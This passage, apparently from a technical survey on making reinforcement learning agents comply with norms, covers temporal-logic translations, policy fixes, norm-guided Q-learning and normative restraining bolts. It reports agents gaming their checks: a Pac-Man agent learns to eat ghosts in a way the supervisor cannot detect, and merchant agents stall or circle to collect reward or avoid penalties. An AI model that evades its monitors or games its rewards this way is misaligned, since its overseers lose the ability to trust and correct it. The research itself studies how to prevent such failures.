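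The obvious translation into temporal logic gives a different answer. If "forbidden" means "never happens", then "permitted", as the absence of a prohibition, means "eventually happens". The ban in section 3 becomes "if the company never collects personal information, it never collects medical information". The company's first offence, collecting personal information, makes the condition false and the formula true, so the ban on the second offence, collecting medical information, no longer applies. Every formula in the translation holds, so the company counts as compliant.

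Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that this shows only that the translation is bad. Being allowed to do something has never meant that one will do it. They leave obligations and permissions untranslated, and write formulas that sort runs into three groups:

- **Fully compliant:** at every step, there is a court order or the company collects neither kind of information.
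- **Weakly compliant:** the company collects personal information illegally at least once, but always destroys it later, and it never collects medical information without a court order.
- **Violating:** at some point without a court order, the company collects medical information, or collects personal information that it never destroys.

Every run belongs to exactly one group, and the company's run is in the third.

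Governatori had anticipated this reply. He accepts that temporal logic can describe the right set of runs, but objects that a person must first work out which runs break the law, the reasoning the logic was supposed to do. In the example, Alechina and colleagues did this reasoning themselves when they replaced "unless permitted to collect personal information" with "unless there is a court order".

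Neufeld and colleagues later proved that no temporal formula can represent an obligation the way a deontic operator does. Suppose a formula meant "p is obligatory" and was true of exactly the runs that comply. Its negation would mean "p is not obligatory", which is a permission. No run can violate a permission, so a run that complies with the obligation also complies with the permission. The formula and its negation would then both have to be true of that run, which is impossible. The proof relies on the fact that a run can comply with two norms that contradict each other.

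### Deriving temporal formulas from norms

The compliant runs can still be described, and Neufeld and colleagues wrote an algorithm that does the reasoning Governatori had in mind. It starts with norms in defeasible deontic logic. For every combination of state labels, a theorem prover derives the obligations, and the algorithm marks the combination as bad if any obligation is unfulfilled. It then outputs a formula that requires the agent to always stay out of the bad states. Neufeld and colleagues proved that, for obligations about states, a run satisfies this formula exactly when it violates no norm. The formula needs no separate treatment of exceptions and constitutive norms, because the prover has already accounted for them in deriving the obligations.

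Norms about actions are harder, because the formulas mention only states. A red light makes a state look bad if the driver must stop, even though the driver can comply by stopping. A second algorithm therefore tests each action in each state, and describes the actions by their effects. In the version of the game where the merchant picks up wood as a separate action, "pick up wood" becomes "there is wood here now, and at the next step this cell is marked as collected". The rule against picking up a second piece of wood then reads:

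G(atWood ∧ hasWood → ¬(atWood ∧ X collected))

Under this formula, the environmentally friendly merchant's best route was the same as under the supervisor. Neufeld and colleagues found the route by hand because the shielding software they wanted to use was still under development, so they checked the formulas but did not test a working shield.

Like the normative filter, the algorithm has to go through a number of combinations that doubles with each label. It also has two weaknesses of its own. First, different actions can have the same effect. The algorithm represents cutting down a tree as "there is a tree here now, and wood here next", which also describes walking from a tree to a neighbouring cell with wood in it. If the forest contained loose wood, the rule against cutting down more trees would also stop a merchant with wood from making that move.

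The second weakness is that the gentle murder problem recurs with contrary-to-duty obligations. For the pacifist merchant, the algorithm produced a formula equivalent to "never be in danger", which stops the merchant from leaving home. When Neufeld and colleagues removed the ban on danger and kept only the duty to negotiate, the best route went through both dangerous areas, and the merchant handed over its goods. Under the supervisor, the merchant avoided the second area.

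Later work also uses temporal logic, but in different ways. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) combines a deontic logic with a probabilistic temporal logic to search for the most rewarding policy that satisfies the norms, though it doesn't yet handle conflicts between norms. According to *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, some of the limits are less severe when the formulas describe violations and the agent learns from penalties, which a later section explains.

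### Policy fixes

Sometimes an agent must follow a new norm after training, and there is no time to retrain it. Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, keep the agent running with a "policy fix". Their method plans while the agent runs and stores nothing in advance, but like a shield it considers later steps. It uses answer set programming (ASP), which Hatschka and colleagues had already used in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP* to filter Pac-Man's actions.

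A policy fix is a changed policy with the lowest possible total penalty for future violations, assuming the environment behaves in the worst possible way. If several policies tie, the fix is the one that stays closest to the trained agent's ranking of actions. A second version, the "utility-based" fix, instead maximizes the expected reward minus the penalties.

Finding the best fix for an entire run is extremely hard, so Adam and Eiter plan only k steps ahead. At each step:

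1. The program receives the current state and the trained policy's ranking of actions.
2. One part of it generates possible sequences of k actions.
3. Another part checks each sequence against everything the environment could do in that time.
4. The solver picks the best sequence, and the agent carries out the first action.

The program can also ignore everything more than r cells away, which keeps planning time roughly constant as the map grows.

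Adam and Eiter tested utility-based fixes on a game called Gardener, in which the agent crosses a grid to reach a target. Any plant or frog in a cell that it enters dies, and frogs move around unpredictably. The agent trained without any concern for them, and the new norm forbids killing. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells with 250 plants and 250 frogs, the averages per run were:

| Method | Plants killed | Frogs killed | Time per step |
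|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy alone | 4.00 | 2.80 | 0.05 s |
| Fix, k = 1, r = 3 | 2.02 | 1.24 | 0.28 s |
| Fix, k = 4, r = 3 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.47 s |
| Fix, k = 6, r = 3 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 1.44 s |
| Fix, k = 6, r = 5 | 1.02 | 0.66 | 6.53 s |

Planning four steps ahead instead of one roughly halved the number of plants killed. Going from four to six steps helped much less and took three times as long. The wider view in the last row made planning far slower without saving more plants or frogs.

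Adam and Eiter point out that their method amounts to the normative supervisor when it plans only one step ahead (k = 1) and r is above 2. Their Pac-Man tests therefore give a rough measure of what looking further ahead adds. In a large maze with four ghosts, the trained policy ate 2.28 ghosts per game and won 81% of 1,000 games. With r = 5 and the vegan norm, planning one step ahead cut this to 0.09 ghosts but lowered the win rate to 78%. Planning six steps ahead cut it to 0.03 ghosts and raised the win rate to 88%. In the usual two-ghost maze, planning one step ahead was enough to avoid nearly all violations, but planning further ahead still raised the win rate from 91% to 95%. Average planning time was at most 54 milliseconds per plan in every setting.

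The method also applies beyond games and learned policies. Adam and Eiter used it on a simulated network router that stores popular content and, when space runs out, deletes whatever has gone unused the longest. One norm forbade keeping news for more than 10 time steps, and another forbade deleting government content less than 20 steps old. In the first of five scenarios, planning three steps ahead reduced violations of the news norm from 504 to 52 and of the government norm from 20 to zero. In the third, government content filled the storage and made violations of the government norm unavoidable, so they fell only from 95 to 88. The router answered fewer requests from storage in only one of the five scenarios.

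A fix still can't prevent a violation that becomes unavoidable more than k steps in advance. If the one-way street is longer than k steps, the car will drive into it. As with a shield, someone must also write a model of the environment for the solver. The check treats every possible move by a frog or ghost as equally serious, however unlikely it is. Adam and Eiter present policy fixes as a temporary measure until a policy trained with the new norms is ready. *OFTEN-DEEPRL* (Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues, 2025) combines the two stages by using answer set planning to teach new norms to neural-network agents on the fly.

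## How can an agent learn from the supervisor's verdicts?

The simplest way to bring norms into training is to let the agent practise only the actions the supervisor allows. In his dissertation, Neufeld tried this on the small Pac-Man maze, and it worked badly. When he switched the supervisor off after training, Pac-Man ate 0.478 ghosts per game. Every Q-value had started at zero and changed only when Pac-Man took the corresponding action. Forbidden moves therefore stayed at zero, and wherever all the allowed moves had negative values, a forbidden one had the highest value.

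With the supervisor left on, Pac-Man still ate 0.138 ghosts per game, and the supervisor reported no violations. Pac-Man had learned to enter the power pellet's cell at the same moment as the ghost, which is the only way of eating a ghost that the supervisor doesn't detect. This was a rare accident for an agent trained without norms, but here it was the only way left to earn the 200 points for eating a ghost, so training reinforced it. Putting the power pellet off limits as well stopped Pac-Man from eating any ghosts, and it won 81.2% of its games.

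The large maze has more deadlocks, in which the supervisor has to let Pac-Man eat a ghost and collect the points. After training there, the hungry policy ate about 1.5 ghosts per game without the supervisor, only slightly fewer than the 1.7 eaten by an agent that had never had any norms.

### A separate reward for compliance

Neufeld's next method, norm-guided reinforcement learning, lets the agent take any action during training but penalizes the ones that don't comply. The agent keeps its ordinary reward function for the task, R_x, and gets a second one for the norms:

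R_N(s, a) = p if action a violates a norm in state s, and 0 if it complies

The penalty p is a negative number, such as −1. The supervisor determines which case applies, at first by checking whether the action was provably forbidden and later by using the repaired definition of a violation. Nobody has to decide by hand which states deserve a penalty.

The agent learns a separate Q-function from each reward. Q_x estimates how much task reward will follow an action, and Q_N estimates how much penalty will follow it. Because Q-learning passes values back from later states to earlier ones, Q_N also covers later violations. For example, the self-driving car might be at the junction before a one-way street that is one step long and ends in an unavoidable violation lasting one step. With p = −1 and γ = 0.9, turning into the street has a Q_N of −0.9, while taking the other road has a Q_N of 0. A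 filter would treat the two roads as equally good because entering either one is legal.

A policy is maximally compliant if no other policy has a higher expected total of R_N from any state, with later penalties discounted. Such a policy may still break norms, since some violations are unavoidable. Many policies can be maximally compliant, and the agent should learn the one that earns the most task reward.

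### Choosing by rank

To find that policy, Neufeld uses thresholded lexicographic Q-learning. "Lexicographic" refers to the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Each objective except the last can also have a threshold, above which further improvement doesn't count. With two objectives, one round of training goes as follows:

1. The agent takes an action and receives both rewards.
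2. It updates Q_N using R_N, and Q_x using R_x.
3. In the new state, it replaces any Q_N above the threshold C_N with C_N itself.
4. It keeps the actions with the highest resulting value.
5. From those, it takes the action with the highest Q_x (apart from occasional random moves to explore).

Neufeld sets C_N to 0. Penalties are never positive, so Q_N is never positive either, and step 3 changes nothing. The agent therefore minimizes penalties first and considers the task only to break ties.

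A lower threshold would let the agent commit some violations for the sake of its task, but it could easily commit too many. If the threshold were −1, an agent that had just committed a violation would treat one more as within the limit and commit it, because Q-values don't include penalties already received. Penalties for breaking norms are rewards given along the way and not just at the end. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) reviews an earlier finding that the method fails when the top-ranked objective gives rewards of this kind.

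In step 2, the ordinary Q-learning update values the next state by its best action. This is correct for Q_N, but for Q_x the best action may be one that the agent will refuse to take. Suppose two legal roads, both with a Q_N of 0, leave a junction. The left road leads to a forbidden cargo worth 100 points, and the right road leads to a permitted cargo worth 10. If the agent learns Q_x independently of Q_N, it values the left road at 90 and the right road at 9, so it goes left, leaves the cargo alone and earns nothing.

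Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by taking the maximum only over the actions that are best for the higher-ranked objective:

Q_x(s, a) ← Q_x(s, a) + α [ R_x(s, a) + γ max Q_x(s′, a′) − Q_x(s, a) ], where a′ must be among the actions with the highest Q_N in s′

The left road is then worth 0, and the agent goes right. With the ordinary update, the agent still breaks as few norms as it can, because Q_N doesn't depend on Q_x, but it may do its task worse than necessary.

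Skalse and colleagues proved that learning with this rule converges to the right policy. The numbers of states and actions must be finite, the rewards bounded, and the agent must keep trying every action in every state while its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. They also treat actions as tied when their values differ by less than a small tolerance, which must be smaller than the gap between any two actions' true values. Read literally, that condition excludes exact ties, although exact ties are what give the task a say here. (Estimates that are close but not equal cause further trouble, for which Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, has a "δ-lexicographic selection".)

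### Why the size of the penalty does not matter

People who train agents with penalties usually have to work out how large the penalties should be. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* proves that here any negative number will do. The argument takes two lines:

- Let n(π, s) be the expected discounted number of non-compliant steps when the agent follows policy π from state s. Each of those steps earns p, so the expected total penalty is p × n(π, s).
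- Since p is negative, this total is highest exactly when n(π, s) is lowest, whatever the size of p.

So the same policies are maximally compliant for p = −1 and p = −1,000, and the choice among them depends only on R_x, which doesn't contain p.

This works only because the agent ranks the two objectives. If it added them, its choice could depend on the size of p. Suppose the private road saves the car time worth 10 points and using it breaks one norm. With p = −1, the sum is 9 and the car trespasses, while with p = −20, the sum is −10 and it takes the detour. An agent that ranks the objectives takes the detour in both cases, however much time the private road saves.

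Neufeld also tested maximizing the sum Q_x + wQ_N, with a positive weight w. A large enough w gives the same policy as the ranking, and there is an algorithm for finding such a weight. But the size of the penalty p now matters, because halving p requires doubling w to keep the same behaviour.

### Filtering, training and both together

The 2022 experiments used the five-by-three maze with one ghost. Neufeld gave Pac-Man a duty to be benevolent and added two constitutive norms: eating a person isn't benevolent, and eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person. Together, the duty and these norms have the same effect as the vegan rule. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

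| Norm-guided training | Filter during the test | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| No | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Yes | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The ranked and summed versions produced identical figures, so each "yes" in the first column stands for both.

Training alone had the opposite effect to filtering alone. Pac-Man won more often than before, but it still ate 142 ghosts. Combining training and filtering worked best on nearly every measure. Pac-Man then ate only one ghost, in another coincidence involving a power pellet.

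A maximally compliant Pac-Man should eat hardly any ghosts, but the trained agent ate 142. Deadlocks can't be the main reason, because the filter would also have let Pac-Man eat a ghost in a deadlock, and with the filter on it ate only one. So in nearly all of these cases, the trained agent probably had a compliant move available and didn't choose it. Most likely, 9,000 games were too few to learn accurate Q-values in every state. The scores also suggest too little training. An agent without norms has every option that a compliant agent has, so after enough training it should score at least as well, but it averaged 441.71 against the compliant agent's 448.23. The proofs about maximally compliant policies assume correct Q-values, which the trained agent probably didn't have.

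Neufeld then gave Pac-Man explicit permission to eat the blue ghost and trained it again. It won 68.5% of its games and ate 0.851 ghosts per game, exactly the same results as an agent trained without a norm. The supervisor had applied the exception, so the penalties disappeared.

Strict ranking did much worse in the large maze, where Neufeld had to estimate Q-values from a few features of the scene. Pac-Man stood still at its starting point, where it could not break the rule. When ghosts move at random, almost any move slightly changes the chance of a later violation. Exact ties are therefore rare, so the task rarely affects which action the agent chooses. Tercan and Prabhu describe a similar failure in a maze where reaching the goal ranks first and avoiding bad tiles second. Discounting makes shorter routes look better for the first objective, so the agent ignores the bad tiles.

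The summed version did better in the large maze. Pac-Man won 91.9% of 1,000 games and ate 34 ghosts. It ate 21 when the filter was also on, compared with 43 with the filter alone.

### The merchant who fights

The pacifist merchant shows a different problem, which more training would not solve. In his 2024 article, Neufeld trained it with norm-guided reinforcement learning. It took the right route and avoided the second dangerous area, but in the first, which it has to cross to leave home, it fought the bandits instead of unloading its goods.

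The penalty is the same for any action that breaks at least one norm, and every action in the dangerous area breaks one. Fighting also breaks the duty to negotiate, but that second violation does not increase the penalty.

The table shows this calculation for p = −1 and γ = 0.9, with made-up task values. It assumes that the merchant leaves the area one step after the attack ends, that this step also violates the ban on danger, and that the merchant breaks no norms after that.

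| Action | Q_N | Violations now | Q_x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | −1 − 0.9 = −1.9 | 2 | 240 |
| Unload | −1 − 0.9 = −1.9 | 1 | 100 |
| Escape | −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71 | 2 | 200 |

Trying to escape ranks last because it fails and keeps the merchant in danger for another step. Fighting and unloading tie on Q_N, so the merchant uses Q_x to choose between them and fights to keep its goods.

The difficulty affects contrary-to-duty obligations in general. They apply only after a violation, and if that violation continues, as it does here, the agent already receives the full penalty whether or not it meets the contrary-to-duty obligation. The environmentally friendly merchant has no such obligation, and it learned the correct behaviour through norm-guided training.

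As a remedy, Neufeld considered making the penalty larger when an action breaks more norms, but was wary of this approach. Someone would again have to find suitable penalty sizes, and in a complex environment it is hard to predict how these will affect what the agent learns.

### Breaking ties by counting violations

Instead, he kept the single penalty and used the number of violations to break ties. The new policy selects an action in three steps:

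1. Keep the actions with the highest Q_N.
2. From those, keep the actions that violate the fewest norms in the current state.
3. From those, take the action with the highest Q_x.

In the table, the first step removes escaping and the second removes fighting, so the merchant unloads. The trained merchant did this in Neufeld's test. Counting the norms an action breaks needs no extra runs of the theorem prover, because the run that shows whether the action complies also gives the count. The agent can store the count during training or look it up in the normative filter.

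Putting Q_N before the count lets the agent accept a violation now to avoid more of them later. If the count came first, the agent would always take one of the least-violating actions. The supervisor already does this, and it leads the car into the one-way street.

Neufeld tested this on a map with four dangerous areas. The first was unavoidable, as before. The merchant could then either enter a second area and meet no more, or go around it and have to cross two others. It entered the second area and unloaded its goods there. By breaking the norm once when it didn't have to, it avoided two later breaches.

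Whether the agent makes this choice depends on the discount factor and on how far away the later violations are. Suppose that each crossing takes equally long, so that crossing an area now counts as 1 and crossing it k steps later counts as γᵏ. The merchant goes in now if the later crossings add up to more than 1:

| γ | Later areas are this many steps further on | Weight of the later crossings | Choice |
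|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 and 6 | 0.73 + 0.53 = 1.26 | Enter one area now |
| 0.9 | 10 and 13 | 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60 | Cross two areas later |
| 0.99 | 10 and 13 | 0.90 + 0.88 = 1.78 | Enter one area now |

In the second row, the merchant puts off its violations and ends up with more of them. A discount factor close to 1 makes this less likely.

The merchant's choice also shows that training and filtering can conflict, although combining them worked so well in Pac-Man. A filter that counts entering a dangerous area as a violation would remove that move whenever a compliant one was available. It would send the merchant around the second area and into the other two. Running a filter on top of a trained agent therefore reduces careless violations but loses this kind of foresight.

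### What the policy minimizes

Neufeld proved that a maximally compliant policy has the lowest possible expected non-compliance count, which he defines as

E[ n₀ + γn₁ + γ²n₂ + … ]

E is the expected value, and nₜ is 1 if the agent breaks any norm at step t and 0 if it doesn't. With p = −1, the total penalty is the negative of this sum, so maximizing the penalty minimizes the sum. The tie-breaking steps choose only among actions that are best on Q_N, so the three-step policy has the same guarantee.

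The sum counts steps that contain a violation, although Neufeld describes it as an expected count of violations. A step that breaks five norms adds no more than a step that breaks one.

Suppose a delivery robot in a hospital has two routes. The first takes it through a ward for one step, in which it enters a restricted area, wakes the patients and blocks an emergency exit. The second takes it across a lawn for two steps, and its only offence is being on the grass. If both routes are otherwise legal and the violations start immediately, then at γ = 0.9:

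| Route | Norms broken at each step | Non-compliance count | Discounted number of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Lawn | 1, then 1 | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 |

The robot goes through the ward. Counting violations doesn't help because the routes don't tie on Q_N, so the second step of the selection never compares them. The policy can therefore commit three violations when two would have been enough, even if the three are much more serious.

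A penalty of −1 for each violation would send the robot across the lawn and make the merchant unload without tie-breaking. The proof about the size of the penalty would still hold in the sense that multiplying all the penalties by the same number would change nothing. But the total penalty, like the supervisor's count, would depend on how the programmer had divided the rules into norms. Splitting "keep off the grass" into two norms would send the robot back to the ward.

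Counting steps avoids that problem but has a similar one, because the count depends on how often the robot's controller makes decisions. If it made ten decisions per second instead of one, the same walk across the lawn would include ten times as many non-compliant steps. Long, minor violations therefore count more than short, serious ones, and a faster controller can increase the difference.

The ranking is also so strict that the agent will give up any amount of task reward for even the smallest reduction in the expected number of non-compliant steps. Neufeld notes that some tasks may be important enough to justify a violation and that his method cannot allow for this. He lists the trade-off as future work.

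### Finding out why the agent broke a norm

When a filter controls the agent, someone can look up which norm ruled out an action. A trained agent acts on its Q-values, which no longer contain the norms. Q_N estimates how many non-compliant steps lie ahead, but it doesn't show which norms the agent will break or where.

If someone notices that the agent has done something wrong, they can run the supervisor on the recorded state and action. If the action really was a violation but the supervisor finds none, either the norms or their translation into logic is too permissive, and someone has to correct the error and retrain the agent from scratch. If the supervisor does find a violation, Neufeld concedes that they still don't know why the agent learned to do it.

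His partial answer is a reporting module, which runs the supervisor only when the agent chooses an action with a violation count above zero. It counts the violations for every available action in that state and can save the full logical theory behind each count.

The reports record violations but not the reasons for them. In the test with four dangerous areas, a report on the merchant's second breach would record that violation but not the two later ones the merchant was avoiding. If the reports included Q_N values alongside the counts, an auditor could see whether the compliant alternative had a lower Q_N than the action taken, which would mean the merchant expected more violations on the other route. Without those values, the auditor can't tell this deliberate breach from a mistake caused by too little training. The module also misses whatever the supervisor misses, including the power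 pellet coincidence.

When the norms change, Neufeld suggests running the supervisor as a filter so that the agent follows the new norms while it retrains.

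## How can an agent learn norms with deadlines and exceptions?

Suppose the merchant must reach the market before sunset. If it is in the forest at sunset, it has kept this norm if it has already been to the market and broken it otherwise. The state and action can be the same in both cases. Norm-guided reinforcement learning then gives both the same penalty, because the penalty R_N(s, a) depends only on the state and action.

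The merchant needs to remember only whether it has been at home but not yet reached the market, and a small automaton can track this. Giving the agent its whole history would also work in principle, but it would then rarely meet the same situation twice, and Q-learning relies on repetition.

### Temporal logic for runs that end

The methods in this section use linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf) because a game or a delivery ends, whereas the temporal logic used for shields describes runs that go on forever. A trace lists the facts that are true at each step of a run.

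The operators are the same as before, but some formulas change meaning. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give the example of "always eventually p". In an endless run, p has to keep recurring, but in a finite run it only has to be true at the last step. If a duty to patrol regularly were written this way, a single patrol at the last step would satisfy it.

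A program can translate any LTLf formula into an automaton, much as is done to build a shield. After each step, the automaton is in a "final" state exactly when the run so far satisfies the formula. In the worst case, the number of states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Neufeld and colleagues point out that most norms have few temporal operators and little nesting, so their automata stay small.

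### The original restraining bolt

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) uses these automata to steer learning agents. A restraining bolt, named after the device that owners attach to droids in *Star Wars* to limit what they do, is a list of formulas, each with a reward. At every step, the agent receives its usual reward plus the reward for each formula that its run so far satisfies.

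The bolt can use information that the agent doesn't have. In one example, a robot at a party earns rewards for delivering drinks and snacks, but can't recognize people or remember whom it has served. The bolt requires it to serve everyone exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. The bolt has its own sensors for identity and age, and passes only the rewards and the current state of its automaton to the robot. In a simulation with two guests, the robot learned to make all four deliveries correctly after about a minute.

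De Giacomo and colleagues also tested their method on the video game Breakout, where a bolt required the agent to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. The same bolt worked for an agent that could only move its paddle and for one that could also shoot. However, they chose the time limit for each experiment so that training would always find a policy that satisfied the formulas. They don't guarantee that a trained agent will satisfy its bolt, since a bolt can require something impossible.

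### Why rewarding compliance goes wrong

These formulas mostly described tasks to complete, and a training run ended once the agent had satisfied its formula. But an agent also complies with a conditional norm when the norm doesn't apply. A merchant forbidden to cut down trees complies at every step it spends away from trees. If each of those steps earns a reward, the merchant can earn more reward by prolonging its run.

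Neufeld and colleagues showed this in 2024 on a small map with one dangerous area, one rock and one tree. The merchant starts in the dangerous area and earns a reward r for every step in which it doesn't cut wood from the tree. They compared three policies:

- **Obey:** fight the bandits, collect the ore and take it to the market. This earns r for 10 steps.
- **Cut the tree too:** collect and sell the wood as well, and lose r for one step.
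- **Stay put:** keep trying to escape from the bandits until the damage reaches its maximum. This earns r for 15 steps, followed by a penalty of 50.

With γ = 0.9, obeying beats cutting the tree only if the reward r is above 103.14, and it beats staying put only if r is below 59.99. No value of r meets both conditions. In the experiments, agents trained this way got stuck in cycles.

The calculation assumes that the merchant loses only one step's reward for cutting the tree. In the original bolt, an "always" formula stays false once the agent breaks it, so the merchant would lose r at every step for the rest of the run. By the same arithmetic, any r above about 22 would then protect the tree. But above about 21.6, the merchant would do better still by obeying the norm and wasting as much time as it could, failing to escape 14 times before fighting its way out and going to the market.

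The original bolt can also give its reward only at the end of a run, so the agent gains nothing by taking extra steps. But the agent then loses the whole reward after a single violation. If dangerous areas are banned, a merchant that has to cross one to leave home would already have lost the reward and would have no reason to avoid the next one.

### Penalizing violations instead

Neufeld and colleagues therefore reversed the scheme. A normative restraining bolt pairs each norm with a penalty and a violation specification, which is a formula that becomes true when the agent breaks the norm. The idea comes from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as something whose neglect leads to a sanction. When a norm doesn't apply, the agent gains and loses nothing. On the small map, any penalty above 103.14 would protect the tree, and a larger one wouldn't give the merchant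 a reason to stay with the bandits.

The table gives the specification for each kind of norm. F stands for "eventually" here, not for "forbidden", and U stands for "until".

| Norm | Violation specification | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional obligation: p whenever q | F(q ∧ ¬p) | At some point, q holds and p doesn't |
| Maintenance obligation: once q holds, keep p true until deadline d | F(q ∧ (¬d U ¬p)) | After q, p fails before the deadline has passed |
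| Achievement obligation: once q holds, make p true at least once before d | F(q ∧ (¬p U d)) | After q, the deadline arrives and p hasn't happened |
| Permission: p is allowed when q and e hold, though forbidden when only q holds | F(p ∧ q ∧ e), with a reward | The agent does the forbidden thing while the exception applies |
| Contrary-to-duty obligation: p is forbidden, but if p happens, then c | F(p) and F(p ∧ ¬c), each with its own penalty | The agent does p; the agent does p without c |

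Keeping a seat belt fastened from take-off until the sign goes off is a maintenance obligation, while reaching the market before sunset is an achievement obligation.

The exact formulas matter in edge cases. A merchant that arrives in the same step as the sunset is late, because the formula requires it to have reached the market in an earlier step. The norm can also be broken only if the sun sets, so if the bandits end the merchant's run in the afternoon, it hasn't broken the norm, although it never reached the market.

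Deadlines also differ in whether the duty persists after someone misses them, and *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn et al., 2007) classifies them partly on this basis. A person who misses the date on an invoice usually still has to pay. But under the achievement formula, the duty lapses at the deadline, so a programmer who wants to require late payment has to add a contrary-to-duty norm.

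### One automaton, step by step

The violation specification for the market norm is F(home ∧ (¬market U sundown)). Its automaton has three states:

- **Idle:** no duty is pending. If the merchant is at home in daylight, the automaton moves to "pending". (If it is at home after dark, the deadline has already passed and the automaton moves straight to "violated".)
- **Pending:** the merchant has been at home and hasn't yet reached the market. If the sun is down, the automaton moves to "violated". Otherwise, if the merchant is at the market, it moves back to "idle".
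- **Violated:** this is the final state, and entering it triggers the penalty.

In every other case, the automaton stays where it is. Suppose the game lasted two days and the penalty were 50:

| Step | Facts | State before | State after | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At home, daylight | Idle | Pending | 0 |
| 2 | In the forest, daylight | Pending | Pending | 0 |
| 3 | In the forest, sun down | Pending | Violated, then reset to idle | 50 |
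| 4 | In the forest, sun down | Idle | Idle | 0 |
| 5 | At home, next morning | Idle | Pending | 0 |
| 6 | In the forest, sun down | Pending | Violated, then reset to idle | 50 |

The reset is an addition to the logic. Once something has happened, it remains true that it happened, so an ordinary automaton for an "eventually" formula can never leave its final state. Without the reset, the merchant would receive a penalty of 50 at every step from step 3 onwards, whatever it did, so it would have no reason to hurry on the second day. With the reset, it receives the penalty once for each missed deadline.

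Maintenance obligations need a different reset, which returns the automaton to the state it was in just before the violation. If a passenger unfastens the seat belt halfway through the climb, the duty stays in force and every further step without the belt counts as another violation. Returning the automaton to its initial state would cancel the duty, because take-off is over and won't trigger it again.

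The automaton records that a duty is pending, but not how many times it has arisen. If a merchant promised two customers separate deliveries by sunset and the labels didn't distinguish between the deliveries, missing both would count as one violation.

### How the agent learns from the automata

The agent needs to know the state of each automaton, because the best action may depend on it. With N norms, its new state consists of the N automaton states and the ordinary state s:

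S′ = Q₁ × … × Q_N × S

Here Qᵢ is the set of states of the automaton for norm i. The new reward is the ordinary one minus the penalties for any norms broken at this step:

R′(q₁, …, q_N, s, a) = R(s, a) − Σ rᵢ, summed over the norms whose automata enter a final state

An exception counts as a negative penalty in this sum. The automaton states contain all the history that the norms depend on, so the enlarged problem is an ordinary Markov decision process and Q-learning works as usual. In Neufeld and colleagues' version of the bolt, the automata also read the agent's action, whereas in the original they read only facts about the world. Neufeld and colleagues needed this change to state exactly that a merchant under attack must unload.

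Training with the automata also takes less computation than training with the supervisor, because each automaton is a small table of transitions. The agent looks up the next state instead of running a theorem prover.

Tracking norms with automata can enlarge the state space. The market automaton alternates between "idle" and "pending", which can double the number of states, and ten norms of this kind could multiply it by 1,024. Conditional obligations without deadlines add no states, because their automata are always in the initial state after the reset. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents* uses only small maps, and a later section covers neural-network versions for larger problems.

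The agent may also have to learn the same thing several times. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) treats restraining bolts and "reward machines" (automata with rewards attached to their transitions) as versions of one construction, and warns that combining the automaton with the environment can lead to redundant exploration. For example, a merchant that has learned its way through the forest while its duty was pending has to learn the way again when the automaton is in the "idle" state.

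### Three merchants

In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues trained the merchant under three sets of norms, for 5,000 episodes each:

| Merchant | Penalties and rewards | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Pacifist | −5 for being in a dangerous area; −120 for being attacked there and not unloading | It unloaded its goods in the first dangerous area and avoided the second |
| Environmentally friendly | −100 for extracting wood from a tree; +100 if it has no wood at the time | It extracted wood once |
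| Early | −50 for not reaching the market before sunset | It took a shorter, less profitable route and arrived in time |

The penalties for separate norms add up here, unlike in norm-guided reinforcement learning. Fighting incurs a penalty of 125 in the step where it happens and unloading incurs a penalty of 5, so the merchant doesn't need a separate rule for breaking ties. The reset was also essential. Neufeld and colleagues note that without it, the merchant would have entered the second dangerous area, since it would have been penalized anyway.

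Penalties don't prevent every kind of delay. For the pacifist test, Neufeld and colleagues set up the game so that the merchant had to keep moving towards the market. When they later trained a merchant without this requirement and with only the ban on danger, it circled near its home until time ran out. Waiting no longer earned it anything, but still let it avoid the penalty for crossing the dangerous area.

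The tests show that the method can produce the intended behaviour, but not how reliably. All three used the same small, deterministic map, and the results are single routes rather than violation rates. Neufeld and colleagues also found the penalties by trial and error, a problem discussed in the next section.

The exception for the environmentally friendly merchant works by cancelling a penalty with a reward. The merchant gets a penalty of 100 for extracting wood from a tree and a reward of 100 for doing so without any wood in its inventory, for a total of zero. This is more fragile than an exception in defeasible deontic logic. Suppose a programmer adds a second exception, also with a reward of 100, that allows the merchant to cut wood in an emergency. A merchant without wood would then qualify for both exceptions in an emergency and get a net reward of 100, which gives it an incentive to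 cut down a tree. In defeasible deontic logic, qualifying for both exceptions would only mean that the prohibition doesn't apply.

### What the bolt cannot derive

A normative restraining bolt contains only regulative norms. The pacifist merchant's bolt penalizes the merchant for not unloading, so the programmer has already worked out that unloading counts as negotiating. If singing also counts as negotiating, someone has to rewrite the formula so that it penalizes only a merchant that neither unloads nor sings.

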